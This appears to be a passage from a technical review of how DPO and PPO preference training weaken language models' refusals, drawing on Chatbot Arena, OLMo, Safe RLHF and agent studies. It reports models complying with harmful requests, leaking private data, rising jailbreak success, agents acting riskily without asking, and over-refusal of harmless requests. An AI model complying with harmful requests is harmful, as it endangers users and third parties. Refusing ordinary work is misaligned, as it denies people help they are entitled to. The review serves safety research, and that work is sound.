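| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
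| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 |

Training on Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score by 24.5 points with the 2023 release and by 33.7 with the 2024 release. Training on any of the other 12 datasets changed the score by at most 2.3 points. Ivison and colleagues give one score per dataset without error bars, so changes of a point or two may be noise.

Most of the DPO runs in the table left the score almost unchanged, so DPO alone does not explain the loss. The amount of data does not explain it either, since SHP-2 has about 15 times as many pairs as the larger Arena set. Human labels alone also do not explain it, because HelpSteer and HH-RLHF use them too, and the human version of AlpacaFarm did about as well as the GPT-4 version.

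A model can become more helpful without losing safety. Training on UltraFeedback with averaged scores improved instruction following by 8.6 points, compared with about 6.5 for the Arena models, and left safety where it was. Safety also changed little when Ivison and colleagues applied their recipe to a newer base model, Llama 3 8B, going from 92.8 after SFT to 91.7 after DPO.

These results are more striking because Ivison and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, a tenth of the value that Kim and colleagues used. At 0.01, a reward gap of 0.03 in favour of compliance would lower the optimal model's refusal rate from 95% to 49%. With a gap that small, labellers pick the compliant answer only 50.8% of the time. Training probably stopped far short of that optimum here. But the Arena runs show that the same settings allowed a large loss of refusals, so the other models probably stayed safe mainly because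 of their data.

### How much of the fall is lost refusal?

The safety score is the average of two tests, ToxiGen and XSTest, and only XSTest measures refusals directly. In ToxiGen, the model continues passages designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier measures the share of continuations that are toxic. For XSTest, Ivison and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify refusals and computed an F1 score. F1 combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused, so refusing safe prompts and answering unsafe ones both lower it.

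Ivison and colleagues do not report separate results on the two tests for their DPO models, but elsewhere they list the SFT model's XSTest F1 as 85.3. If that figure comes from the same test run, the SFT model's average of 91.8 implies that about 98.3% of its ToxiGen responses were not toxic. We can then work out two extreme cases for each Arena model, one in which the whole fall comes from ToxiGen and one in which it all comes from XSTest.

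| | SFT model | Arena 2023 | Arena 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 91.8 | 67.3 | 58.1 |
| Toxic responses if only ToxiGen changed | 1.7% | 51% | 69% |
| XSTest F1 if only XSTest changed | 85.3 | 36.3 | 17.9 |

An F1 of 36.3 would mean a severe loss of refusals. A model that never refused a safe prompt would get that score by refusing about 22% of unsafe prompts, and would get an F1 of 17.9 by refusing about 10%. By the same reasoning, the SFT model must have refused at least 74% of unsafe prompts.

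The true split lies between the extremes and could be close to either, so the fall of 24.5 or 33.7 points should not be read as a fall in the refusal rate. But the ToxiGen part may also include some lost refusals, because a model that declines to continue a hateful passage produces no toxic text. If it later stops declining, its ToxiGen result gets worse.

For the other 12 datasets, the small changes in the average could hide changes that cancel out. If a model refused fewer unsafe prompts but also fewer safe ones, its F1 might barely change. A stable safety score is therefore good evidence that refusals didn't collapse, but weaker evidence that they stayed the same.

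### Why Chatbot Arena?

Ivison and colleagues conclude from the fall in the safety score that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic responses. Pasch found that ethical refusals rarely beat ordinary answers, which suggests a slightly different explanation. Voters may want an answer and tolerate some toxicity to get it, which would also lower the score.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) fits the second reading somewhat better. It compares the traits that people reward in Arena data with those they reward in two other human preference datasets, MultiPref and PRISM. Arena voters were roughly neutral on whether a response was less harmful or included ethical considerations, whereas people in the other two datasets favoured both. Ethical considerations were relevant to 19% of the Arena comparisons, compared with 27% in MultiPref and 48% in PRISM, which focuses on value-laden topics. But Arena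 voters could be neutral on average and still prefer toxic answers on the few prompts where toxicity was an option.

Ivison and colleagues also removed ties from the Arena data, because DPO needs a winner and a loser. This may have sharpened the signal, since it discarded votes that an answer and a refusal were equally good.

The prompts could matter as well as the votes, since people on Arena ask whatever they like. Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the several older collections its prompts came from and trained a model on each part, which helps to separate the two effects.

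| Source of the UltraFeedback prompts | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 87.5 | 50.3 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 90.6 | 48.7 |
| Flan V2 | 20,939 | 91.3 | 48.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 91.6 | 45.4 |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 92.2 | 45.5 |

The lowest score, a dip of 4.3 points, came from the ShareGPT prompts, which are taken from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. This could be because real users' requests are more likely than textbook-style tasks to include something a model might refuse. The quality of the responses seemed to matter less. Ivison and colleagues also built three sets of 10,000 pairs from the responses of strong, middling and weak models, and training on these sets gave safety scores of 90.1, 91.5 and 90.4, respectively.

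The ShareGPT part of UltraFeedback and the 2023 Arena data each have about 20,000 pairs with prompts from real users, and training on either raised instruction following to between 50 and 51. But safety fell by 4.3 points with the ShareGPT data and by 24.5 with the Arena data. A major difference is that GPT-4 ranked the responses in UltraFeedback, while members of the public ranked those in Arena. Kim and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often gave harmful responses a low score for helpfulness even when they answered the question directly, so its labels reflect some safety even though they are nominally about quality. The responses also came from different sets of models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the judges.

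The drop in safety score from training on Arena data also depended on the algorithm. PPO with a reward model trained on the 2023 votes lowered the score by about half as much as DPO did.

### Newer models at the DPO stage

The experiments so far used models that are now two or three generations old. More recent evidence comes from the OLMo models. Their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the model saved after each training stage, so anyone can compare the same model just before and just after DPO.

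In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels scored how strongly OLMo-3-7B-Instruct expressed a range of values after each training stage. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. *Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the same study, grades each value by how many of its examples are refusals. By this measure, the base model was unsafe, two rounds of SFT made it safer, and DPO undid some of that change.

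Sun, Conmy and Engels also predicted much of the change from the preference data alone, before any training. For each pair, they took the difference between the model's activations on the winner and on the loser, then checked how closely it matched the activation pattern associated with each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the predictions ranked the values in exactly the right order. This suggests that the loss of safety came largely from what the winners had in common, rather than from a random side effect of further training.

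In OLMo 2, the predecessor, the loss was large but confined to certain requests. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, identifies a type of harmful request that the 7-billion-parameter model refused after SFT but often answered after DPO. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model refused plainer versions of the same requests both before and after DPO, so a benchmark made up only of plain requests could have missed the problem.

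Refusals can weaken even when the preference pairs are about safety. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a model trained on safety preferences refused about 85% of a set of toxic prompts, less than before training. Refusals of these prompts fell under every training condition in the main comparison. Replacing the original labels with a new set, also meant to promote safety, reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 3 percentage points but made no detectable difference to refusals of toxic ones.

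### Which pairs are responsible?

A safety loss can come from sources other than preference data. In *Follow the Gradient*, for example, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) traced one to harmless-looking examples in SFT data. But Xiao and Aranguri could compare OLMo 2 immediately before and after DPO, so they looked for the cause of its safety loss among the roughly 378,000 preference pairs used in that step.

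Their method represents both the change in behaviour and each training pair as lists of numbers that can be compared. They began with 150 harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. For each request, they fed both responses through the SFT model, averaged its activations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the answer's. They then averaged these differences to get a direction that represents the unwanted change. When they pushed the SFT model's activations in that direction, the model began to comply with the same type of request, which is evidence that the direction affects compliance.

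They then computed a similar difference for every preference pair, subtracting the losing response's activations from the winning response's, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference pointed in the unwanted direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the winning response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the losing response refused. Such pairs should weaken refusals most directly, and they appeared in a dataset that its developers had built to improve a general-purpose assistant.

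To test whether these pairs caused the change, Xiao and Aranguri edited the data and reran DPO from the SFT model. They measured harmful responses to 120 prompts they had not used to find the pairs.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap winner and loser in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from 4 of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

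The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the dataset. Removing them did not hurt the model's scores on mathematics or instruction following, or increase over-refusal on XSTest. Swapping the labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Ranking the pairs with an AI judge or a gradient-based method was less effective than the activation method at this scale, but more effective when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

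Goodfire describes many of the responsible pairs as apparently mislabelled. The success of swapping supports that description, but some pairs are more ambiguous. In one of the five top-ranked pairs, the winning response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the losing response was a refusal. Many people would call that request tasteless rather than dangerous, and a labeller could reasonably prefer the poem. The test prompts included requests such as spreading false information about a competitor. If training on pairs about crude or explicit writing made the model more willing to help with those, compliance must have spread from milder requests to more harmful ones.

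The dataset also contained many pairs in which the winner refused and the loser complied. In one, the winner refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show, which is plainly over-refusal. Xiao and Aranguri found a cluster of these pairs when they grouped similar ones, yet compliance with harmful requests still rose overall. Adding examples of good refusals to a preference dataset therefore does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests, particularly if other pairs reward compliance with similar requests.

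A later project from the same company, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), found a similar problem in newer data. It covers Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train more recent OLMo models, and the preference data for Tülu 3. Running DPO on models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters improved their general performance but made them substantially more likely to answer harmful requests. In many of the pairs responsible, the prompt used a fictional setting to justify a harmful request, and the preferred response went along with it while the rejected one refused.

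According to Goodfire, editing the data or adjusting how the model learned from it produced similar performance gains without the loss of safety. The company is building the technique into a product, and its announcement gives no figures for the size of the loss. Still, the finding matches what happened with OLMo 2, and both fixes kept DPO and targeted the pairs that rewarded compliance.

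## Do refusals fade more without an explicit reward model?

The most direct test, from 2024, had mixed results. When researchers trained a model on public votes that tend to go against refusals, DPO reduced its safety about twice as much as PPO did. On four other datasets, neither method reduced its safety.

Most other comparisons of the two methods used labels that favoured safety, so they measured how well each method teaches a model to refuse. A method that does this well may not preserve refusals when the labels favour helpfulness.

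### Solutions that fit the same data

DPO and PPO have the same ideal solution for any given reward, but a finite set of comparisons never determines the reward completely. Xu and colleagues proved that, given the same preference pairs, every solution PPO can produce is also a possible solution for DPO. Suppose a reward model fits the pairs as well as any function can, and PPO then solves its objective exactly. By the same cancellation as in the DPO derivation, the resulting model's implicit reward fits the pairs equally well, so the model also minimises the DPO loss.

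The reverse is not true. In the paper's counterexample, a model can respond to a prompt with A, B or C. The reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which A beat B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the trained model's probabilities of A and B. The reference model's probabilities for the two are equal, so they cancel, and the DPO loss is

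$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This reaches its minimum of zero when $b$ is zero and $a$ is anything above zero. A model that always gives A therefore minimises it, but so does one that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time, even though the preference data contains no comparisons involving C. PPO cannot produce the model that favours C, because it puts an infinite penalty on giving a response that the reference model never gives.

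The theorem shows that the DPO loss permits bad models, but not that training will find them. The counterexample also requires the reference model to give C zero probability. A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, and in that case DPO and PPO have the same set of solutions. Any DPO solution then has an implicit reward that fits the data as well as possible, and PPO would produce the same model if its reward model had learned that reward.

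Even so, PPO would favour C only if the reward model made a specific error. Suppose the reference model gives C one time in a million. The reward model would then have to score C about 1.5 points higher than A for PPO's ideal solution at $\beta = 0.1$ to favour C over A by nine to one. DPO has no separate score for C, so the probability of C can rise without that error.

### What PPO gains from its own samples

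PPO trains on the current model's own responses (on-policy), so if C becomes more likely, the model starts to generate it and incurs the penalty. If C's probability has gone from one in a million to 90%, the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 1.4 points. Unless the reward model scores C at least that far above the alternatives, PPO will make it less likely again. DPO lacks this correction because it never generates C during training.

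Xu and colleagues tested this in a toy setting with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference pairs covered only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of some responses outside the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some of these responses too highly, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low. PPO found the best solution.

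The effect was more extreme in competitive programming. After one pass of DPO on correct and incorrect programs, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless code. The SFT model had solved 15.2%, and PPO raised that to 22.4%.

PPO's penalty should be much better at preventing gibberish than at preserving refusals, because the reference model's chance of complying with a harmful request is rarely as low as one in a million. If it complies 5% of the time, raising that to 95% incurs a penalty of only about 0.3 points per compliant response at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model scores compliance even modestly higher than refusal, the difference would outweigh that penalty.

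The reference model may also change during training. Xu and colleagues' best PPO recipe gradually updated it to follow the model being trained. They argue that a fixed reference can hold a model back on difficult tasks. But if the labels favour compliance, a moving reference would gradually become more compliant too, and the penalty for moving away from it would do less to preserve the original refusals.

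### Chatbot Arena votes under both methods

Ivison and colleagues ran the most directly relevant comparison for lost refusals. They trained their SFT model, which had a safety score of 91.8, on five datasets with both DPO and PPO. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same preference pairs and used prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, so some DPO scores differ slightly from those in their larger comparison of datasets.

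| Preference data | Safety after DPO | Safety after PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |

Ivison and colleagues list safety among the areas where PPO improves most on DPO, with an average lead of 2.3 points. That lead comes entirely from the Arena data. Across the other four datasets, DPO leads by an average of 0.2 points, which is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

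With training on the Arena votes, safety fell by 24.5 points under DPO and 12.4 under PPO. Instruction following rose by 6.6 points under DPO and 5.5 under PPO. PPO therefore achieved about 83% of DPO's gain in instruction following with about half of its safety loss, so it didn't simply change the model less overall.

This still does not show that the reward model caused PPO's smaller loss of safety. PPO also trained on fresh responses and applied its penalty to them. The strength of the penalty may have differed too, and a stronger penalty could explain some of PPO's smaller loss of safety. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO's results depended on tuning this strength. PPO's 12.1-point lead is also in the combined safety score, which measures more than the refusal rate.

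PPO was not safe on this data either. It scored 79.4, well below DPO's score with any dataset that did not come from Chatbot Arena.

### When the labels put safety first

Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap on the dataset from *Safe RLHF*, but they were teaching safety to a model that initially gave safe responses only 41.6% of the time. The model was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca's instruction data. They merged the dataset's two rankings into one label, preferring the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

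The harmless ratios in the table come from the cost model that Dai and colleagues released, which was not used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, the chat model from the same release, so a score of zero would mean a model is as helpful as Beaver.

| Training | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca data | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
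| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on fresh samples, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on fresh samples, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

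DPO did worst when it started from a model whose usual responses differed from those in the dataset. Further SFT on the safe responses raised the harmless ratio after DPO by 16.4 points, although part of that gain may come directly from the SFT. PPO had little room to improve with the extra step because its harmless ratio was already 99.5%.

Removing preference pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised DPO's harmless ratio from 71.8% to 80.8%, but lowered PPO's from 99.5% to 92.6%. Those pairs may have taught the reward model to distinguish degrees of harm. During PPO, the language model could then generate a refusal, get a high score for it and learn to refuse more often, even if neither response in a training pair was a refusal. With DPO, it could only learn from those pairs to prefer one harmful response to the other.

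After Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs of two safe responses, DPO scored 95.8%, slightly ahead of PPO's 94.9%. The comparison is not quite fair because DPO had the further SFT here and PPO apparently did not. The PPO model had also become so cautious that it often declined to answer. Its reward model now learned only from pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, so refusing was always a good way to score highly.

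If PPO's advantage comes from a reward model that generalises beyond the responses in the data, that generalisation could be harmful when the labels reflect only helpfulness. A reward model trained on those labels might give higher scores to more complete answers to harmful requests, and PPO could then produce answers more compliant than any in the dataset. The Arena result suggests that this effect did not outweigh PPO's other advantages there, but Xu and colleagues' safety results cannot rule it out elsewhere.

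PPO and DPO were both trained on only the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which would have been a useful test if safety had been measured. Instead, the models were scored with a general reward model. PPO scored 0.602, DPO 0.544 and the SFT model 0.532.

### Later tests of learning safety

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), presented at a European computational linguistics workshop in March, found a much smaller gap between DPO and PPO. The team started every method from the same SFT version of the original LLaMA-7B and trained on a mixture of ordinary instruction-following preferences and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Their main safety measure was how often a model gave a harmful answer to a harmful question, as judged by a larger Llama model.

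They also tested two methods that help separate the possible causes. In best-of-16 sampling, the unchanged SFT model generates 16 responses to each prompt, and PPO's reward model selects one. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) trains the model to imitate the winning responses and prefer them to the losing ones, without a reward model or a reference model.

| Method | Harmful answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor |
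|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

DPO gave fewer harmful answers than PPO on two of the three test sets and nearly the same number on the third. This fits Xu and colleagues' result on filtered data, because in both cases every safety pair contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. On such data, DPO seems able to teach safety about as well as PPO.

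Janiak and colleagues used a stronger penalty for PPO ($\beta$ = 0.4) than for DPO ($\beta$ = 0.1), though. They tuned PPO's penalty to limit how far the model moved from the reference model, because refusals of harmless prompts rose steeply when it moved further. With a weaker penalty, the PPO model might have given fewer harmful answers but refused more harmless questions.

The near tie also comes from a single base model. When Janiak and colleagues used Qwen2, the DPO model answered about 42% of the harmful questions in both BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, but they did not run PPO on Qwen2 for comparison.

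Methods with explicit reward models did better in another test on newer base models. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained two Llama 3 models and Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF. Their DPO baseline followed the same safety-first rule that Xu and colleagues used. They compared it with Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and with Reward Soup, which runs PPO separately for each goal and merges the resulting models.

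GPT-4o gave the DPO models harmlessness scores between 6.3 and 6.5, while the PPO-based models scored between 7.5 and 8.7. The PPO-based methods had more information to learn from, because they used the helpfulness and safety rankings separately, whereas DPO got a single merged label. However, the PPO-based models were sometimes less helpful. On Mistral-7B, Safe RLHF scored 3.4 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 for DPO.

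The ranking also depended on the measure. According to Perspective API, an automatic detector of toxic language, the DPO versions of both Llama models were slightly less toxic than the PPO-based versions. A method can be better at avoiding toxic language than at refusing harmful requests, or the reverse.

### Is it the reward model or the fresh samples?

DPO can match PPO's safety when it gets fresh data. In the iterative version that Xu and colleagues tested, the SFT model generated new responses, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. The trained model then became the reference for the next round. The harmless ratio reached 86.7% after one round, 99.7% after two and 99.9% after three.

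The DPO loss itself had therefore not been limiting safety. But the procedure added a reward model and on-policy data at the same time, and its later rounds also changed the reference model, so the result cannot show which change helped.

The first round is the cleanest comparison because it and the 71.8% run began from the same model. Fresh samples ranked by a reward model added about 15 points. Xu and colleagues did not run two experiments that would help explain this gain, one in which the reward model relabels the original responses and one in which people label fresh responses.

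After four rounds, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but less helpful. Its helpfulness score was −2.96, compared with +1.69 for PPO from the Alpaca model and +4.47 for PPO after the further SFT. PPO therefore kept some of its advantage in helpfulness even when DPO had both a reward model and recent samples.

In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, using a reward model to choose among 16 responses from the SFT model reduced harmful answers far less than training the model on the reward model's scores. On DataAdvisor, this best-of-16 selection reduced harmful answers from 91.3% to 73.9%, while PPO with the same reward model reduced them to 2.0%. If each response had an independent 8.7% chance of being safe, a set of 16 would include at least one safe response about 77% of the time. Best-of-16 gave a safe answer only 26% of the time, so either the model's responses to a given prompt were very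 similar or the reward model often scored a harmful response above a safe one.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two factors in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. (They are a different group from the developers of SafeDPO.) They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason before answering, then trained it further with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and a similar amount of computation for each. For DPO, they ranked eight responses to each prompt using the same reward as in reinforcement learning, so DPO benefited from the reward but learned from a fixed set of responses.

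Reinforcement learning gave the best balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions. Kim and colleagues also varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. With reinforcement learning, a larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but more likely to refuse harmless ones. The change had little effect with SFT or DPO. Since DPO and reinforcement learning used the same reward, this suggests that fresh samples matter separately from the reward.

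The penalty for moving away from the reference model is unlikely to explain the result, because its coefficient was only 0.001 in the reinforcement learning runs. But there were other differences. Kim and colleagues used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value model, and their version of DPO added an SFT term for the preferred responses.

They rewarded safe responses to harmful prompts and helpful responses to harmless ones, so this again tested how models learn safety. When they trained only on harmful prompts with only a safety reward, the model stopped reasoning properly and refused harmless requests too, which showed how closely reinforcement learning follows its reward. If fresh samples make a model respond more strongly to its reward, they could also speed up the loss of refusals when the reward favours complying with harmful requests.

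### Mixed preferences and ordinary tasks

DPO and PPO had similar side effects when the training data mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF, then trained each one separately with DPO and PPO. PPO used a public reward model, fine-tuned on the same data, that ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly.

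Both methods made the models better at recognising immoral actions. On average, the models failed to recognise 56.8% of the immoral actions before this training, 38.3% after SFT and PPO, and 40.3% after SFT and DPO. Toxicity hardly changed overall, but agreement with stereotypes rose sharply, mostly during SFT.

The study didn't measure refusals of dangerous requests, but it ran a similar test on privacy. A user gave the model personal information, such as a phone number, said it was private, and then asked for it. The right response was to decline. Leaks rose by an average of 12% across the models and both methods, mainly during DPO and PPO rather than SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that helpfulness pairs made the models more inclined to comply with the latest request. PPO's explicit reward model did not prevent the loss of refusals on this test.

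Training on ordinary tasks can also weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks, and here the absence of a reward model does not seem to be the main cause. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives, none of which used an explicit reward model, on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks. The task data, the optimisation settings and the small set of trainable weights were the same for all six.

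The training objectives had similar effects after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but their effects differed more after several hundred thousand. SFT and DPO led to the steepest increases in successful jailbreaks, while ORPO led to much smaller ones. ORPO has no reward model either, so the lack of one cannot explain the difference between DPO and ORPO. Jailbreaks rose under DPO even though its data included unsafe answers among the rejected responses, which should have discouraged harmful answers.

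ORPO had looked much worse than DPO when Janiak and colleagues tested how well each method taught safety. They noted that ORPO changed the length of the model's responses least, possibly because it also trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. A method that changes a model less may be worse at adding refusals but better at preserving them. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different models and data, but it is another reason not to treat a method's success at teaching safety as evidence that it preserves safety.

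The size of these differences is less certain than their direction. Averaged over all amounts of training on the mathematics data, jailbreaks succeeded 6.8% of the time after ORPO, 8.5% after SFT and 9.1% after DPO. The highest figure, 11.5%, came from fine-tuning with an explicit penalty for diverging from the reference model, even though Vennemeyer and colleagues report that this penalty slowed the increase in larger training runs. On the other three datasets, the averages for the six objectives were within about two percentage points of each other. The DPO loss printed in the paper also leaves out the reference model. If they trained with that loss, rather than simplifying it for the paper, they did not use standard DPO.

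Reinforcement learning can preserve safety when its reward doesn't depend on compliance. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied models rewarded only for correct answers, such as programs that pass their tests. This training maintained or improved the models' safety on five sets of harmful prompts.

They also derived a limit on how far safety can change at the optimum:

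$$|\text{change in safety}| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

Here $s$ is the probability that a response is safe, $g$ is the probability that it succeeds at the task, and the covariance and average are over the reference model's responses. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Helpful-only labels break that condition on harmful prompts, because the responses that earn more reward tend to be the unsafe ones. In the earlier example, the model refuses 95% of the time, complying has a reward advantage of 0.3, and $\beta = 0.1$. Substituting that reward for $g$ gives a change of about 46 percentage points, which matches the earlier fall from 95% to 49%. Cho and colleagues also give a more general worst-case limit that does not require the covariance, but in this example it is about 213 percentage points,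 which is more than a refusal rate can change.

Cho and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT but did not test DPO, and their SFT models were public releases trained on different data. They say safety is harder to separate from capability with DPO and RLHF than with rewards for correctness. In their view, the problem depends on whether the reward is tied to safety, and an explicit reward model trained on human preferences does not avoid it.

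### Does the algorithm or the data matter more?

The studies answer different questions because they held different things fixed and rewarded different behaviour.

| Study | Held fixed | What training rewarded | DPO against an explicit reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | Starting model, preference pairs | Varied by dataset; overall votes for Chatbot Arena | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Preference pairs; starting model in some runs | Safety first, then helpfulness | Yes |
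| Janiak and colleagues | Starting model, preference pairs | Instruction following and safety | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | Base models, dataset | Helpfulness and safety | Yes, but with different labels |
| Li and colleagues | SFT model, preference pairs | Helpfulness and harmlessness, mixed | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | Starting model, prompts, computation | Safety on harmful prompts, helpfulness on others | Both methods used the reward |
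| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Task data, optimisation settings | Correct task answers | No |
| Cho and colleagues | Starting model in some comparisons | Correct task answers | No |

Only Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO by taking a model that already refused reliably and training it on labels that tend to disfavour refusals. In their experiment, the choice of data affected safety more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing UltraFeedback with Arena votes lowered the safety score by 24.6 points under DPO and 12.4 under PPO. Switching from PPO to DPO lowered it by 12.1 points on the Arena votes and by less than one point on any other dataset.

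DPO therefore probably loses more refusals than PPO on some data, but the only direct evidence is one comparison on one dataset with a Llama 2 model. The results on learning safety suggest that sampling fresh responses during training accounts for part of PPO's advantage. None of the studies shows that the lack of an explicit reward model causes refusals to fade. A developer who switched to PPO but kept training on the same votes should still expect a substantial loss of safety.

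## Does safety training survive a later round of DPO on helpfulness?

In one experiment, Plaut (2026), *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models with DPO on safety and then on helpfulness, and about 84% of the safety gain remained. "Safety" here usually meant taking care with legitimate requests, not refusing harmful ones. Results from chat models vary more.

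### Agents, tools and two scores

Plaut studied agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as email or a file system. The 144 tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a second language model simulates the tools, so a careless action does no real damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the dose.

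A third model, the evaluator, gives each attempt a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 3. A safety score of 3 means the agent's actions had almost no chance of causing harm. A score of 0 means it took risky steps without asking, and severe harm was likely. The helpfulness score reflects how likely it is that the agent accomplished the task. ToolEmu's own helpfulness instructions also rewarded safe behaviour, so Plaut removed every reference to safety from them. Typical scores look like this:

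| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Notices missing information and offers the user clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information first, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

To build preference pairs, Plaut had 27 models attempt every task, then paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2. Plaut used the safety score for the safety dataset, the helpfulness score for the helpfulness dataset, and the average of the two for a third dataset, meant for training on both at once.

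Each run trained on 72 tasks and tested on the other 72, and Plaut repeated the experiment with three different splits. Plaut also used two evaluators, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B. Models trained on one evaluator's scores were tested with the other's, so they could not do well just by learning one evaluator's quirks.

All four original models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4) scored poorly on safety from the start, because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut had expected them to behave safely at first and then lose that safety during helpfulness training, as earlier studies of chat models had found. Plaut therefore trained them on safety first, so that they had safe behavior that helpfulness training could erode.

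### How much of the gain survived

Plaut's persistence measure compares three versions of a model. If $S$ is the average safety score after a given course of training, then

$$\text{safety persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 2.5 on safety after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.3 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its safety persistence is (2.3 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that the later helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0 would mean that the model was no safer than after helpfulness training alone. Helpfulness persistence is the same calculation with the two goals swapped.

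| β | Safety persistence, average | Range across models | Helpfulness persistence, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.12 to 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.64 to 1.05 | 0.04 | −0.21 to 0.27 |

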